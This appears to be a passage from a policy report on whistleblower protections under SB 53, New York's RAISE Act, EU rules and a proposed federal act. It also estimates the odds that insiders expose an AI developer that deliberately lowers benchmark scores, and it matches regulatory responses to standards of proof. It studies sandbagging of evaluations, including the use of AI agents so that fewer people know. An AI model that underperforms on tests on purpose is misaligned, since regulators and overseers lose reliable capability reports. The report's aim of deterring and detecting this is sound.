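| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody under the Act itself; the state's general law protects employees and contractors | Violations of law, and dangers to public health or safety | The state attorney general, among others | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
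| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company | For retaliation: reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

Any California-based employee can report a suspected violation of the state's SB 53, but only staff responsible for risk get special protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, according to Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear how many employees are in this second group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

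SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors or outside evaluators. This is a serious omission for detecting manipulated benchmark scores, because AI companies often use contractors to test safety, and a contractor who sees the developer weaken a test would be an excellent witness.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for risk staff. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the company must update the employee who made a report monthly and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director whom the employee accuses. The channel could stop a team leader who acted alone, but it is less likely to work if senior executives gave the instruction to underperform.

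The fines under SB 53 are small. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue of more than $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The Institute for Law and AI also considers the $10,000 fine for retaliation small. However, an employee can also sue for damages, and the burden of proof can shift to the employer, which makes it easier for the employee to win.

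The EU's fines are large enough to matter to the biggest companies. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have given enforceable protection to workers who report breaches of the AI Act. Developers who signed the Code have also promised not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks.

The final RAISE Act (New York State Assembly, 2026) bans the same kinds of false statement as SB 53 but has no section on whistleblowers. Whistleblowers must rely on the state's general law, which the Institute for Law and AI considers broader than California's. In September 2026, before the Act had taken effect, New York began asking AI workers to report companies that may be breaking state law (Clark, 2026, *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*). Workers can report anonymously through the attorney general's portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe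 or illegal development practices*, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover contractors nationwide, and no employment contract could waive its protections. In June 2026, its sponsors offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

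### Whether these laws cover a lowered benchmark score

A developer that reported a deliberately low score on a test of biological weapons knowledge would probably break California's SB 53, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models. The word "misleading" matters because a developer can report a genuine score while hiding that it used weak settings. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should not protect a deliberate deception but could protect a careless test.

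A low score on an ordinary coding or mathematics benchmark is much less likely to count. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer could argue that its ECI value is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

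The company's safety framework can also help, because large developers are not allowed to make misleading statements about following their frameworks. If the company promises in its framework to use full elicitation on the benchmark, secretly weakening the test would break that promise. But the company writes the framework, so it can make the promise narrower.

SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. 凤凰网科技 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer. The ban on false statements about frontier models might therefore not cover a false statement about one of those models, although the separate ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk could still apply.

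In the EU, a signatory that weakened a test for systemic risk would break its commitment to proper elicitation. The AI Act also allows fines for giving the European Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, which could include a request for ordinary benchmark scores. In the US, knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but no agency currently collects ECI scores for a pacing rule.

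The main gap in whistleblower protection therefore concerns false scores on ordinary benchmarks that a developer publishes voluntarily or gives to a private index keeper. A California employee who reports such a score may have no violation to cite, and so no protection. SB 53 protects reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to Epoch AI or a journalist.

A pacing law could close the gap by requiring developers to submit the scores it uses, banning them from knowingly submitting misleading scores, and protecting anyone who reports such scores, including contractors and outside evaluators. New York could start without new legislation, because the office that will administer the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements.

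### The chance that someone reports

Suppose 20 people know that a score is false and each has a 2% chance a year of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report within a year is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%.$$

That exceeds the 20% chance of exposure that would deter the developer of the unreleased model in the earlier example. But the 2% is invented, and the result depends on several other assumptions.

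| Assumption | Chance of a useful report |
|---|---|
| 20 people, one year | 33% |
| 20 people, one year, but only half of reports lead to exposure | 18% |
| 20 people, first 90 days | 10% |
| 5 people, one year | 10% |

The 90-day figure matters for rules that impose a waiting period, because a developer that skips a 90-day wait could finish the restricted research before anyone reports the violation. The threat of later penalties might still deter the developer.

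Colleagues' decisions to report are correlated because they share managers and a workplace culture. Suppose each of the 20 people at one company in ten has a 20% chance of reporting, and nobody at the other nine would report. The average is still 2% per person, but the chance of at least one report at a randomly chosen company falls to about 10%, because the people willing to report all work at the same place. Some may also stay silent because they expect a colleague to act. Once someone has reported, others may follow, which gives investigators more evidence.

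Volkswagen's emissions cheating, which lasted about seven years, is a useful check on the formula. If only 20 people had known and each had a 2% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report in that time would have been about 94%. Yet outsiders' road tests exposed the cheating. One case can't establish a reporting rate, but this one is a reason not to rely on the 33% figure.

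#### Small teams

A developer can limit how many people know that a model is underperforming on purpose. One or two people could turn down its reasoning for an official test without telling anyone why. If AI agents run the experiments, even fewer people could be involved, which makes Dean and Larsen's record of the agents behind each job more important.

Hiding the model's ability from staff is harder. Hundreds of researchers may use a strong internal model and notice that its published score looks too low. They might not know the reason, but they could tell a regulator which model to test.

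#### Confidentiality agreements and shares

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now bars contracts that would stop risk staff from making protected reports. Such contracts may still discourage people who aren't sure their report is protected.

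Even without retaliation, employees who own shares also have a financial reason to stay silent, because a scandal could make their shares worth less. A reward could offset some of the loss. Under US securities law, whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. Brundage and colleagues' level 4 also includes bounties for reporting theft or hidden computing power. But 30% of a $1 million penalty is $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo had at stake.

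#### Mistaken reports

An employee may mistakenly report a low score as deliberate underperformance, not knowing that the company removed hacking data for safety or that a sabotaged model belonged to a research project. If each of 200 employees at an honest company has a 0.1% chance a year of making such a report, the chance of at least one that year is about 18%.

The law should protect employees who report deliberate underperformance if they reasonably believed it occurred, since few people would report anything if they could be fired for an honest mistake. The regulator can protect the company by checking the records confidentially before naming anyone. Reports that include a document or a date are easier to check and should take priority.

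### What each kind of evidence adds

In the earlier screening example, 54 underperforming models and about 50 others failed both checks, so a company whose model failed both had about a 52% chance of being guilty. Suppose an insider then produces a message ordering staff to keep the score below the limit. If such a message is 100 times as likely to turn up at a guilty company as at an honest one, the chance rises to about 99%. A message that only asks staff to keep testing costs down might be twice as likely at a guilty company, which would raise the chance to just 68%.

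An insider's document may show what the developer knew, which statistical flags and re-tests do not. But the document could be forged or leave out important context, so investigators should compare it with the company's own copy and with logs that the insider could not have changed.

### Matching the response to the proof

How sure a regulator needs to be depends on the harm of each possible mistake. Let $F$ be the harm of acting against an honest developer and $M$ the harm of failing to act against a deceptive one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if the chance of guilt is greater than

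$$\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

A regulator shouldn't use the same standard of proof for every response, because some mistakes do more harm than others. To illustrate with invented numbers, if wrongly restricting an honest developer is a third as harmful as failing to restrict a deceptive one, the regulator should impose the restriction once the probability of guilt reaches 25%. If a wrongful fine is nine times as harmful as a missed one, it should impose the fine only once that probability reaches 90%. The developer with a 52% chance of guilt would then be restricted but not fined.

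| Response | Suitable standard | Evidence that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the score as provisional and ask for records | Reasonable suspicion | A statistical flag or a specific insider report |
| Correct the score | More likely than not that it is too low | A re-test with proper controls |
| Assume a higher capability for now | More likely than not that essential evidence is missing | Refused access or deleted logs |
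| Impose a fine for deception | Clear and convincing evidence of intent | Internal results together with instructions to hide them |
| Prosecute someone | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Documents and testimony about that person's actions |

To impose a civil fine, American courts usually require only proof that a violation was more likely than not. A higher standard of proof for deception would better protect honest developers but let more dishonest ones escape fines. The higher standard is easier to accept if the regulator can correct scores quickly without proving intent.

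In the example with the reported score of 174, a statistical flag would justify asking for the test records. If a re-test gave 177, the regulator could adopt that score and apply the limit of 175 at once. If the company refused the re-test, the regulator could assume that the model was as capable as the best rival until the regulator got a proper result. Only the fine would have to wait until investigators knew why the manager had asked for a smaller token budget.

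A penalty should also remove the benefit of cheating. If a false score let a company skip a 90-day wait and the chance of exposure was 33%, a wait imposed after exposure would have to last about 270 days to cancel the expected gain.
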